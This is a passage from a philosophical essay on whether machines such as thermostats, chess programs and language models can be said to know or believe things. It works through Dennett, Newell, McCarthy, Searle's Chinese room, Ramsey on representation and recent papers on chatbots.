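In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the system's parts and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes the system will do what it is for. McCarthy (1990), in *Taking the Design Stance to Language and Intentionality*, retells Dennett's example of a traveller who sets a motel alarm clock and relies on it to wake him without knowing whether a quartz crystal or a balance wheel keeps its time. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then expects it to do whatever would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true.

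The intentional stance is quick but risky. A chess player who assumes that a program will notice her threat avoids a lot of calculation, but she will be wrong if the program has a bug.

The computer scientist Allen Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, used this kind of prediction to define knowledge. His principle of rationality is that if an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it will select that action. Knowledge is then whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle. Under his further rules, an agent may take either of two actions that lead to the same goal, but it prefers an action that serves two goals. Suppose a woman can walk to work through the park or along the high street, and she also needs bread. If only the high street has a bakery, she will go that way.

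Newell admits that such predictions often fail, and calls his account radically incomplete. His example is Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess knows which of two doors hides a tiger. The other hides a beautiful rival, whom the princess's lover must marry if he opens that door. The story ends after the princess signals to him which door to choose. Someone who knew all her beliefs and goals still could not say which door she chose, even though she knew where the tiger was.

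Newell also accepts that an agent, as he defines it, knows everything that follows from what it knows. This is the problem of logical omniscience again, but he treats his definition as an approximation. It works well for predicting that a man will find his own bedroom, but badly for predicting what the man will deduce from unfamiliar axioms in ten minutes.

Newell's definition does not require what the agent "knows" to be true. To predict that a man will drive to a restaurant that closed last week, we have to ascribe to him the false belief that it is open. Philosophers would therefore say that Newell has defined belief. But the difference between knowledge and true belief can matter to prediction too. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Timothy Williamson imagines a burglar who ransacks a house all night looking for a diamond he knows is there. If the burglar had believed in the diamond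 only because someone told him, wrongly, that it was under the bed, he would probably have left after looking there. His belief that the house contained a diamond would have been true but easy to shake. Williamson does not define knowledge by what it predicts, but an interpretationist can use his point. A language model that says Paris is in France but switches to Belgium as soon as a user objects is like the burglar whose true belief is easily shaken.

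### What the thermostat believes

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argues that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. He thinks that ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but hardly useful, since everyone can understand a thermostat without doing so. He chose the example partly to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy.

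Let B(s, p) mean that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. For a thermostat set to 20 degrees, McCarthy's simplest version of B is this:

| Temperature | What the thermostat believes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 19 degrees | "The room is too cold" | Turns the heating on |
| Between 19 and 21 degrees | "The room is OK" | Leaves the heating as it is |
| Above 21 degrees | "The room is too hot" | Turns the heating off |

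McCarthy also gives the thermostat a goal, that the room should be OK. The thermostat has no opinion about the weather or the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heating is on, and it doesn't believe that it believes anything. The words in the table belong to our language, and McCarthy sees no need to say that the thermostat understands the concept "too cold".

Anyone can write down a silly list of beliefs for a machine, so McCarthy also needs a way to criticise such lists. He writes β(W, M, B) for the claim that B is a good account of what machine M believes in world W, and he deliberately leaves the conditions for a good account rather vague. The beliefs should include some obvious consequences of one another, be mostly consistent, and change sensibly as information comes in. The machine should do what it believes will achieve its goals. It should believe what it asserts, unless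 the account also gives it a goal that involves lying. If two accounts explain the machine's behaviour and inner changes equally well, the one with fewer beliefs is better, so a stone that never changes or does anything gets no beliefs.

McCarthy compares the search for a good account to breaking a code. A code-breaker can rarely prove that her solution is the only one, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. A thermostat is like a very short message, and McCarthy finds two accounts of it. The first is the one in the table. In the second, the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. He doesn't think it's clear which is better, although the second would make it easier to describe a faulty thermometer.

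He also considers a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut. He would still like to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because this would help someone trying to repair it. The thermostat's belief no longer affects the heating, so ascribing that belief has to be justified by predicting what would happen if someone reconnected the wires.

Ascribing beliefs to thermostats can be practical in a bigger system. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house grew too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that the rooms were cold or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was. Neither did; a controller had failed to turn off the hot water because a valve was stuck. McCarthy could use these questions to decide where to look without knowing how any of the thermostats worked.

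### A thermostat and a chess program

We can measure how much ascribing beliefs improves a prediction by the bits of uncertainty it removes. An observer who knows only that a thermostat is equally likely to turn the heating on or off is uncertain by 1 bit, so ascribing beliefs to it can remove at most 1 bit. In an invented chess example, a program has 32 legal moves that seem equally likely to the observer, so she is uncertain by log₂ 32, or 5 bits. If she assumes that the program wants to win and has noticed that its queen is in danger, she can rule out all but four moves, which reduces her uncertainty to log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

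| | Uncertainty at the start | After ascribing beliefs and goals | After tracing the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat in a room at 17 degrees | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Chess program with 32 legal moves | 5 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

Attributing beliefs to a thermostat adds nothing for someone who knows how its metal strip works. She can see that the strip has closed the circuit, and she would need to know the temperatures at which that happens before she could say what the thermostat believed.

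Tracing the chess program's code would predict its move perfectly, as long as the program doesn't choose at random. But if choosing one move takes a billion instructions, a person following one instruction a second would need about 32 years. Ascribing beliefs to it takes a few seconds and removes three of the five bits of uncertainty. It also supports predictions that aren't about any particular move. For example, a beginner can be confident that a strong program will beat her even though she has no idea how.

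A second computer could run a copy of the program much faster than a person could, but McCarthy replies that a simulation may still be far too slow in other cases and doesn't establish general truths. For example, a thousand simulated games would not prove that the program never gives away its queen for nothing. The beliefs ascribed to a system can also stay the same when the mechanism changes. One thermostat may contain a metal strip and another an electronic sensor, but the same three beliefs describe both.

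### Does a machine stop knowing once someone understands it?

The comparison suggests an objection. If a chess program has knowledge because nobody can follow its code, then its knowledge seems to be a fact about our ignorance. The thermostat would count as knowing that the room is cold to a child who has never seen inside one, but not to an engineer. McCarthy gives this objection some support by saying that all his reasons for ascribing beliefs come from limits on what people can find out and work out.

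His distinction between legitimate and useful ascriptions is part of an answer. The engineer doesn't need to ascribe beliefs to the thermostat, but that doesn't make the ascription wrong, just as a map of a short street can be accurate even if someone who can see the whole street doesn't need it.

McCarthy also argues that some of these limits would apply to any observer. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off by fixed rules, depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Patterns in this grid can work as computers, so McCarthy imagines robots that live in it and know both its rules and its starting state. They still cannot calculate what other robots are about to do, because a simulation inside the grid runs more slowly than the grid itself. No shortcut could work for every arrangement of cells either, because a robot that had one could predict its own next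 action and then do something else. McCarthy concludes, without claiming to prove it, that a successful robot would have to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the others.

Dennett argues that even an observer without these limits would miss something by ignoring beliefs. In *True Believers* (1981), he imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from the movements of particles. They can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares. But unless they think of him as wanting those shares, they will not see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market.

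In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what makes such a regularity real. A picture can be described by listing the colour of every dot in it, and Dennett holds that the picture contains a real pattern if a shorter description is possible, whether or not anyone ever thinks of it. The website Geometry Matters illustrates this with six checkerboard images by the philosopher Tyler Millhouse. Each takes up 65 kilobytes when stored dot by dot. The clean checkerboard compresses to 1 kilobyte, and four images with increasing random noise compress to 19, 30, 46 and 58. The noisiest stays at 65, so it contains no pattern that the compression could use.

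The chess program's record can shrink in a similar way. Suppose it plays a thousand games of 40 moves each. At 5 bits a move, listing its moves takes 200,000 bits. If ascribing beliefs and goals to the program always narrows the choice to four moves, each move takes 2 bits and the list takes 80,000, plus a sentence or two describing those beliefs and goals. These numbers don't change when somebody learns to read the code, so on Dennett's answer the ascription no longer depends on the observer's ignorance.

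However, a description based on beliefs is not always the shortest. If the program's code takes up 8 million bits, it is much longer than the record of a thousand games. But over a million games, the plain list grows to 200 million bits and the list based on beliefs to 80 million, while the code still takes 8 million and predicts every move once the opponent's moves are known. If only the best compression counted as real, the program would lose its beliefs once it had played enough games. Dennett avoids this result by requiring only that a description be shorter than the plain list. This is a modest standard, and the thermostat's three beliefs also meet it, because they shorten a minute-by-minute record of when it switched the heating on or off. Dennett accepted that thermostats belong at the bottom of the same scale as people, with no sharp line in between.

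He also accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, one simple with many exceptions and the other complicated with few. Neither has to be mistaken, so there may sometimes be no fact about which beliefs a system has. Millhouse (2021) thinks this leaves it unclear how real Dennett's patterns are supposed to be, and proposes asking instead how hard it is to read a pattern into a physical system faithfully. If the system really has the pattern, a short program can translate between them. For a thermostat, the translation is a line or two about the position of the strip. For Putnam's rock, it would have to list the rock's physical states one by one, because nothing else connects them with the states of the automaton.

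### Libraries, librarians and chatbots

A language model is more like the chess program than the thermostat, because nobody can follow its billions of weights by hand. Anyone who assumes that a chatbot knows where Paris is and wants to be helpful can predict most of what it will say on the subject. Such predictions will sometimes be wrong, as they would be for the model that answers "Berlin" to one wording of a question and "Hamburg" to another.

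Goals make the predictions harder to judge. If a user asks a chatbot to play a man who thinks the Earth is flat, it will say that the Earth is flat and defend the idea. One interpreter may ascribe that belief to it, while another may say that it knows the Earth is round and wants to please the user. The second interpretation fits McCarthy's rule about assertions that serve a goal. The two interpreters can test their views by asking the chatbot to stop acting. But an interpreter who adds goals whenever she likes can explain any behaviour, for example by saying the model answered "Hamburg" because it felt like teasing. McCarthy's preference for accounts with fewer beliefs is some protection against this.

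In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They think that the models have inner states that represent the world, but are less sure that chatbots are disposed to act in the way that beliefs and desires require. They argue that the answer depends on whether a chatbot's words are stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of goals. Its behaviour in games suggests that it may form plans of the right sort, but they do not find the evidence decisive. Their caution seems sensible, because a chatbot that tries to win in one conversation may help its opponent in the next.

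Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, are much more confident. They start from everyday observations, such as ChatGPT understanding a question about the capital of France and answering it. They then add assumptions about how mental states depend on one another. For example, it is hard to see how anyone could answer a question without understanding it and having some belief about the answer. From these observations and assumptions, they conclude that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They say their argument does not presuppose functionalism, but it resembles an interpretationist's because it starts from what the system does rather than its inner workings.

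Some critics hold that text prediction explains everything a language model does, just as wiring explains what a thermostat does. Cappelen and Dever reply that nobody knows how to explain all the relevant behaviour without mentioning what the model understands or believes.

They also object to treating a model's mistakes as proof that it has no mind. Children talk nonsense and make things up, and aliens with perfect memories would be unfair to deny that we have minds because we cannot recall what happened 742 days ago. Mistakes alone are not proof, but an interpretationist can't ignore them. Ascribing a false belief to a child who always says that seven eights are 54 predicts her next answer very well. But if a model's answer changes with the wording and nobody can say how, no belief predicts it, and the interpretationist has less reason to ascribe one.

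In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald examine the view that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written but has no thoughts of its own. They argue that this view can account for the new sentences models produce, because those sentences may get their meaning from the human writing behind them. The view has more trouble explaining how a model can use a new name to refer to a new thing. Suppose a user describes three stray kittens and the model starts calling the grey one "Biscuit". No earlier writer used the name for that kitten, so the earlier writing doesn't explain why the name refers to her.

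When a person names a kitten, her intention explains what the name refers to. Lederman and Mahowald point out that an interpretationist can say the same about the model if intentions explain its behaviour well. They do not claim that the model would have to be conscious or even intelligent, since interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and intentions. A defender of the library view might object that "Biscuit" refers to the grey kitten only because the user accepts the name. That is plausible if the user keeps using the name, but less so if he closes the window without reading the model's reply.

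### The same behaviour from different insides

L. A. Paul complains that interpretationism is too coarse because it groups together systems that work quite differently inside. Newell deliberately defines an agent so that an observer can predict its behaviour without knowing anything about its internal structure. He treats differences between systems as differences in how they access their knowledge. Two pupils might both know that seven eights are 56, one by heart and the other by adding up sevens. It seems right to say that they know the same thing but arrive at it differently.

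The complaint is stronger when it concerns understanding, since the pupil who adds up sevens may understand multiplication better. A harder sum would reveal this difference, much as further questions distinguished LOOK-UP from EQUATION. But no question would distinguish Block's table of every conversation from a system that worked out the same replies, so the interpretationist has to either credit both with the same beliefs or examine their inner workings after all.

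Dennett sees an advantage in not looking for a separate inner state for every belief. He reports a programmer's remark that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped predict the program's behaviour, although its code contained no such explicit rule. A causal-role theorist who requires a separate part for each belief would have to deny that the program had this belief.

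McCarthy was stricter about chess programs than Dennett. He held that they had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, and that this explained many of their weaknesses. McCarthy (2006) later pointed out in *The Philosophy of AI and the AI of Philosophy* that even Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could not express that it considered many more irrelevant moves than a human does, or draw conclusions from this. McCarthy also ascribed beliefs to inner states and wanted changes in those states to make sense as changes of belief. He thought definitions based on behaviour alone were awkward, because a man may think his friend thick-headed but be too polite to say so.

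Goldstein and Levinstein look for both inner representations and dispositions to act, so they could give different verdicts on two systems that behaved alike. Their approach answers Paul's complaint, but they give up the idea that a system has beliefs whenever attributing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour well.

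## The argument that every mechanism would then know something

McCarthy attributed three beliefs to his thermostat. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, objected that if thermostats have beliefs then "the mind is everywhere", and that a theory with this consequence cannot explain how minds differ from anything else.

### The door, the stomach and the thermostat

People say that an automatic door knows when to open because it has a photoelectric cell, or that an adding machine knows how to add but not how to divide. Searle thinks they talk this way because tools serve human purposes, which makes it feel natural to describe them as having purposes and knowledge of their own. He regards these remarks as metaphors that prove nothing about machines. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, since he understands English well, French less well and German less still, but he thinks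 a computer has no understanding at all, not even the limited kind he has of German.

The paper's main argument is the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to match the symbols by their shapes and pass other symbols back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them, and Searle concludes that a computer following the same rules understands nothing either. One reply is that the man is only part of a system that includes the rules and the sheets of paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese.

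Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. He adds that if the systems reply were right, internal organs would understand things too, since the stomach can also be described as taking in information, processing it by a program and producing a result. Searle argues that it makes no difference that the stomach takes in food, because the Chinese symbols carry no information for the man either. Observers treat the symbols as information, and they could treat the contents of a stomach the same way.

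This argument works only against someone who thinks that any input, any output and some program between them are enough for understanding. Searle's example is a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answers questions about stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out without paying, the program can answer that he did not eat it, although this isn't in the story. An observer could label some state of a stomach "he did not eat it", but the label would not supply an answer to the next question, or to the same question about a man who left a large tip. A causal-role theorist can require one set of states to deal with all of these questions, much as Chalmers did in his answer to Putnam's argument about the rock.

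Searle then quotes McCarthy's claim that having beliefs seems characteristic of "most machines capable of problem solving performance". He takes this to include most of the machines in the room, such as the telephone, the tape recorder and the light switch. That is a misreading, since a light switch doesn't solve problems. But Searle would still object to attributing beliefs to a thermostat. He holds that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false.

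He admits that he asserts this without argument. Scientists do sometimes give up the examples they started with. Many people once thought it obvious that whales were fish, but zoologists got a better theory of fish by leaving whales out. The comparison is imperfect because anatomists discovered new facts about whales, while nobody expects to discover anything new inside a thermostat.

Searle also challenges his readers to imagine what it would take for a thermostat to have real beliefs, which can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. A thermostat certainly can't believe anything anxiously, but McCarthy ascribes mental qualities one at a time and doesn't accept that a machine lacking one must lack all the others. The absence of anxiety or superstition would therefore not persuade him that a thermostat has no beliefs.

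### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that Searle had misunderstood him. He had not meant that all machines have beliefs, and did not have telephones, light switches or calculators in mind. He considered it useful to ascribe beliefs to a system only when that is the best way to express what somebody knows about it, as is sometimes the case with thermostats. An adult can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. The child may know nothing about metal strips, but she knows what it is to be fooled and could probably work out that an ice cube would have the opposite effect.

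McCarthy did not think that a more complicated machine is always a better candidate for having beliefs. His example in 1979 was the car, which has a more complicated mechanism than a thermostat but is difficult to describe as believing or wanting anything. He thought the same might be true of a computer's hardware without its program.

McCarthy's own rules do not clearly support these exclusions. They exclude a stone because it does nothing, but a light switch does something. Suppose we say that the switch believes somebody wants light when it is up and nobody does when it is down, and that its goal is to give people light when they want it. This account explains everything the switch does. It even allows for error, since a switch knocked by a cat can be said to have a false belief. McCarthy could reply that nobody needs such an account, since anyone can see that up means on. But by his own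 standards that makes the account useless but still legitimate, and Searle's complaint was about which ascriptions are literally true.

In the 1979 paper, McCarthy extends knowledge even further. He writes that a program that plans trips will have to ascribe knowledge to travel agents and airline computers, and might treat a book as having a passive form of knowledge. A book doesn't do anything, so passive knowledge seems to be just information that a reader can use.

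In his reply to Searle, McCarthy also defends simple cases by comparing them with 0 and 1. Mathematicians count both as numbers, even though nobody needs a number system to deal with an empty box or a box with one thing in it. They do so partly because arithmetic would be awkward otherwise. If 0 were not a number, for example, 5 − 5 would have no answer. Euclid defined a number as a multitude of units, which excluded 1, and later mathematicians were right to use the word more widely.

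To complete the comparison, McCarthy would have to show that leaving out thermostats makes a theory of belief worse. There is some reason to think it would. An engineer could give a thermostat a second sensor, then a record of past winters, then a way to plan around fuel prices, then the ability to ask the owner when she will be home. Someone who ascribes beliefs to the original thermostat can describe each change as adding beliefs or goals, while someone who doesn't has to decide which addition produced the first belief. Searle could answer that the original thermostat can lack beliefs even if there is no exact point at which they begin, just as one grain of sand is not a heap even though there is no exact point at which added grains become one.

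### The argument in steps

Searle did not set out his complaint about thermostats as a formal argument, but it can take this form:

1. To know something is to have states that do such-and-such.
2. Every mechanism has states that do such-and-such.
3. So every mechanism knows something.
4. A word that is true of everything marks no difference between one thing and another.
5. So the word "knows" is empty.

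The first premise is the functional account under attack, and "such-and-such" stands for whatever job a particular version assigns to the states. Someone can avoid the conclusion by rejecting functional accounts altogether, as Searle does, or by specifying a more demanding job for the states, so that the second premise is false.

The fourth step does not follow from the third, because the third is about mechanisms and the fourth is about everything. If rocks and clouds are not mechanisms, "knows" still distinguishes mechanisms from them. A critic can repair the argument by counting every physical object as a mechanism, but then the second premise has to be true of rocks as well.

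### Stones that want to reach the centre of the Earth

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle later gave a version of the argument that does cover everything. He distinguishes three kinds of talk about intentionality. A man who wants a cold beer has intrinsic intentionality, by which Searle just means real intentionality. A map of California really is about California, but only because people made it and use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. As-if intentionality is not real intentionality, because people are only talking as if something had mental states. His example is a 1988 article in *Pharmacology* that describes the digestive tract as highly intelligent and its wall as a "gut brain" that makes decisions, because it senses what is in the food and adjusts its contractions.

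Searle sees nothing wrong with such descriptions if nobody takes them literally. But he argues that anyone who denies the difference between intrinsic and as-if intentionality must accept that everything in the universe is mental. Everything obeys the laws of nature, so it behaves as if it were following a rule. A dropped stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the Earth and were following the rule d = ½ × g × t² to get there.

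One can agree with Searle that the stone's desire is only a metaphor but disagree about why. William James suggested a different reason in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings drawn towards a magnet press against a card placed in the way and stay there, whereas Romeo finds a way round or over a wall that separates him from Juliet. On this view Romeo has a real desire because he would use different means to reach the same end, while a stone lying on a shelf doesn't move to the edge. A functionalist can therefore also distinguish real desires from as-if ones by what a system's states do.

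The thermostat is more like the filings than like Romeo. It keeps the heating on longer if somebody opens a window, but it has no other way to warm the room if somebody cuts its wires. The gut is a harder case because it has its own large network of nerve cells, and Searle may be too quick to treat its intelligence as obviously a figure of speech. He does concede some marginal cases, such as grasshoppers and fleas.

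Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, argues that an unconscious state can really be about something only if it is accessible in principle to consciousness. The example of the stone doesn't support this requirement, because James's test excludes the stone just as well. The philosopher Paul Churchland, reviewing Searle's book for the London Review of Books, thought that Searle's criticisms of artificial intelligence depended on a supposed gulf between mental and physical phenomena. Searle would have rejected that description, since he holds that consciousness is a biological feature of brains, as digestion is of stomachs.

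### Which accounts make the second premise true

The second premise is true under the computer scientists' definition of knowing as having a local state, because even a rock with only one state then knows every truth of logic. It is not true on Dretske's account, which also requires belief, because most mechanisms have no beliefs.

Reliabilism also doesn't imply that every mechanism knows something, even if reliabilists stop requiring belief and accept any output that can be true or false. A corkscrew produces no such outputs, and a clock that is an hour fast produces only false ones.

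Whether the second premise is true depends on what causal-role theorists require for knowledge. If any cause and any effect will do, nearly everything counts as knowing something. Requiring behaviour suited to a fact excludes the corkscrew but not the automatic door, which opens when somebody is there. Requiring inference as well excludes the door.

Interpretationists are more exposed to this argument than they may seem. Dennett pointed out in *True Believers* that we could explain a lectern's behaviour by saying it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which would correctly predict that the lectern will not move. He excluded the lectern because the story lets us predict nothing we could not predict already. That is a sensible answer, but anyone who has looked inside a thermostat can also predict what it will do without attributing beliefs to it, and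 Dennett did allow thermostats some beliefs. An interpretationist who wants to exclude light switches as well will probably need something like James's test.

### Mass and place

The word "mass" is a counterexample to the fourth premise. All bodies have mass, so a courier learns nothing from being told that a parcel has mass, but he learns a lot from being told that its mass is 20 kilograms. The amount of mass also explains how a body behaves, since acceleration is force divided by mass. If friction is negligible, a push of 10 newtons accelerates a 2-kilogram trolley at 5 metres per second squared and a 10-kilogram trolley at only 1.

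To use this reply, someone who thinks that everything knows something must say how much each thing knows. Several measures are available, but they rank things differently. Suppose a printed list gives the capitals of 100 countries correctly, and a pupil gets 85 of them right. Suppose someone who knows no geography would think each capital equally likely to be any of 100 cities. The list then carries about 664 bits (100 × log₂ 100). The pupil's answers carry about 504 bits if her mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong cities. The thermostat in this comparison is wrong one time in a thousand.

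| | Share of answers that are right | Information carried | Conclusions it can draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed list | 100% | About 664 bits | None |
| Thermostat | 99.9% | About 0.99 bits | None |
| Pupil | 85% | About 504 bits | Many |

The thermostat is more accurate than the pupil but scores far lower on information. The list scores higher than both on accuracy and information, but most people would say that only the pupil knows any geography. Measures of mass do not conflict in this way. A courier gets the same answer whether he puts a parcel on a balance or times how quickly it bounces on a spring.

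Some systems can be ranked by how much they know without using numbers. If one thermostat distinguishes "cold", "mild" and "hot", and another only "cold" and "not cold", anyone who knows the state of the first can work out the state of the second. The first therefore knows everything the second does and more. A rock with a single state ranks lowest, because anyone can work out its state without looking at anything. In bits, one state can carry at most log₂ 1 = 0 and two equally likely states log₂ 2 = 1, so McCarthy's comparison with 0 and 1 fits the rock and the simplest thermostat fairly well. But this ordering can't rank a doctor against a plumber, because each knows things the other doesn't. It would also rank a rock far above any thermostat if the arrangements of its moving atoms counted as states.

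Location may be a better comparison than mass, because knowledge is always knowledge *of* something. Everything is somewhere, but "in Paris" is still a useful phrase because not everything is there. Similarly, if everything knew something, saying that a particular thermostat knows the room is cold could still be informative. McCarthy made a related point when he wrote that ascribing a mental quality to a machine must distinguish its present state from other states it has been in or could be in, or from the states of other machines. Saying that the thermostat believes the room is cold meets this condition, since an hour ago it may have believed the room was OK.

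So the fourth premise is false as it stands. Even if everything knew something, which would make "knows something" uninformative, "knows that the room is cold" would still be informative.

### Cells and bacteria

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela deliberately gave cognition a very wide scope. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), they held that to live is to engage in cognition, with or without a nervous system. They defined a living thing as one that continually makes its own parts. A bacterium's chemical reactions build its membrane, for example, and the membrane keeps those reactions going by holding the chemicals together. On their view, an organism knows its surroundings to the extent that it acts in ways that let this process continue, as a bacterium does when it swims towards sugar.

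This definition counts every bacterium as cognitive, but it excludes rocks, thermostats and language models because they don't make their own parts. Maturana and Varela would therefore still agree with Searle about the thermostat.

A word that applies equally to moss and to crows does not help explain how they differ. Maturana and Varela can describe which changes each organism responds to and how, but then that description explains most of the difference, not the word "cognition". Their definition also has little to do with propositional knowledge, since a bacterium's swimming can succeed or fail but isn't true or false.

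Dennett and the developmental biologist Michael Levin defended an almost equally wide scope in a 2020 essay, *Cognition All the Way Down*. They want biologists to treat cells and tissues as agents with goals, though not as thinkers. In 2012, Levin's laboratory reported an experiment that shows why this might be useful. The researchers produced tadpoles whose eyes, jaws and other facial parts were in the wrong places. As the tadpoles grew into frogs, many of these parts moved along unusual paths and ended up roughly where they belonged.

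Like Romeo and unlike the filings, the tissues reached the usual result by an unusual route. A biologist who assumes that they have a target can predict this, while one who assumes that each part always moves a fixed distance in a fixed direction will predict a deformed frog. The first biologist can also ask how the tissue stores the target and whether she can change it. This is a good reason to talk about goals in this case. It doesn't show that the tissue knows anything in the way a person knows that Paris is in France, but Levin and Dennett don't need to show that.

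### Representations and relays

William Ramsey proposed a stricter test in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). He thinks that anyone who calls an inner state a representation has to explain how it does the job of representing. He gives a gun's firing pin as an example of something that doesn't do that job. The pin reliably moves when someone pulls the trigger, setting off the cartridge, and the gunsmith put it there for that reason. But nobody supposes that the pin represents the pull; it is a relay, which only passes on a cause.

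The thermostat's metal strip is much like the firing pin. Someone who says the strip represents the room's temperature can describe what happens above the candle as a mistake. But an electrician can explain the same events by saying the strip opens the circuit when warm, whatever warmed it, and the word "represents" adds nothing to her explanation. The word may still help a child who doesn't know about the strip, so the thermostat can pass McCarthy's test but fail Ramsey's.

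A car that steers by a stored map is different. If the map shows a bridge 200 metres north of its real position, the car may slow down in the wrong place, choose a poor route to the hospital and give the wrong arrival time. One error explains why these three failures occur together, but only if we treat the mark on the map as standing for the bridge and not just as a relay.

One objection is that every component of the car's computer is a relay that passes on electrical signals. This is true, so one has to apply the test to the map as a whole. Another is that the test may be too strict. Ramsey concluded that many states that scientists call representations are really relays, including the firing of brain cells when a certain kind of edge is in view. Anyone sure that these cells represent edges will take this as a reason to reject his test.

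If the test is sound, though, it gives functionalists a principled way to reject the second premise. The test depends on what a state does in a system, not on what the system is made of or whether it is conscious, and most mechanisms fail it. LOOK-UP also seems to fail, because each of its entries only connects one question with one answer. A language model passes if it uses some of its inner states as the car uses its map, but nobody can tell whether it does from its answers alone.

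### The verdicts so far

The table below shows whether, under each account, each of four things would know a particular fact: that the sun has been shining (the rock), that the room is cold (the thermostat), how far an object falls in two seconds (LOOK-UP) and that Paris is in France (the language model). The rock would know its fact only under the first account, and only under a condition that real rocks rarely meet. The argument that everything would know something is therefore a serious problem for that account, but for the others the disputed cases are the thermostat and the language model.

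| Account | Rock | Thermostat | LOOK-UP | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local states that carry information | Yes, if only the sun can warm it | Yes, if nothing can fool it | Yes, if the entry could not have been wrong | Yes, if its training could not have misled it |
| Information that causes a belief (Dretske) | No | No | No | Only if it has beliefs |
| Reliably produced true belief | No | No, unless its states are beliefs | No, unless its entries are beliefs | Only if it has beliefs, and then it depends on the type of question |
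| Instrumental knowledge (Paul) | No | No, because she requires adaptive, generative, goal-directed behaviour | No, for the same reason | Yes |
| Causal role: the fact causes the state, and the state causes suitable behaviour | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Causal role that includes inference | No | No | No | Depends on its inner workings |
| Best prediction of behaviour | No | Yes, but the ascription is hardly useful | Yes, but the ascription is hardly useful | Yes, where its answers are stable |
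| Living as cognition (Maturana and Varela) | No | No | No | No |
| Representation that is more than a relay (Ramsey) | No | No | No | Depends on its inner workings |
| States accessible to consciousness (Searle) | No | No | No | Not merely by running its program |

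## The view that knowing or understanding requires conscious experience

Searle's Chinese room argument of 1980 concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. A further premise, which Searle defended in 1990, is needed to reach the conclusion people often draw from the argument, that machines understand nothing because they experience nothing.

### What the man in the room lacks

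In the full version of the story, the man in the room also answers questions in English, his native language, and Searle supposes that his answers in the two languages are equally good. When the man writes in English that the customer did not eat the burned hamburger, he knows he is writing about a hamburger, but when he gives the same answer in Chinese, he knows only that one squiggle goes after another. Searle concludes that understanding must be something other than having the right inputs, outputs and program.

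According to the systems reply, the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds by imagining that the man memorises the rules. He argues that if the man still doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either, because it is now just a part of the man.

That step is unreliable, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A bicycle has round wheels without being round itself. Suppose someone hands the man a note in Chinese saying that the building is on fire. He may write back a fluent request for directions to the nearest exit and then stay in his chair. A defender of the systems reply can say that he would behave this way if two systems shared his head and only one controlled his legs.

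Searle replies to this idea that the two systems would not be even remotely alike, because only the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. A causal-role theorist can accept this difference and explain it without mentioning experience. The man's English words are linked to his memories of meals and to what he does when he is hungry, while his Chinese symbols are linked only to one another.

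Another reply adds some of the missing links by putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle puts the man inside the robot instead. Some of his symbols now come from the camera and others move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands no Chinese. In another version, the man opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes that copies the connections in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle finds it absurd to suppose that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. In each case he has good reason to say that the man doesn't understand, but his opponents' claim is about a larger system that includes the man. He fairly objects that they simply assume this system understands, but he hasn't proved that it doesn't.

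Searle also points out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and asks why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. But a computer that simulates a waiter adding up a bill does add up the bill. The comparison supports his argument only if understanding is more like rain than like addition, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Even if Searle's Chinese room argument succeeds, its conclusion is about programs, not experience. Searle held in 1980 that understanding depends on the causal powers of brains, and that Martians made of different stuff might have those powers too. Someone could accept this and still believe that a creature with the right chemistry but no experiences would understand Chinese. Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, quote a later essay in which Searle said he had shown that running a program is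 not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". He needed a link between consciousness and intentionality to make experience a requirement for understanding.

### The connection principle

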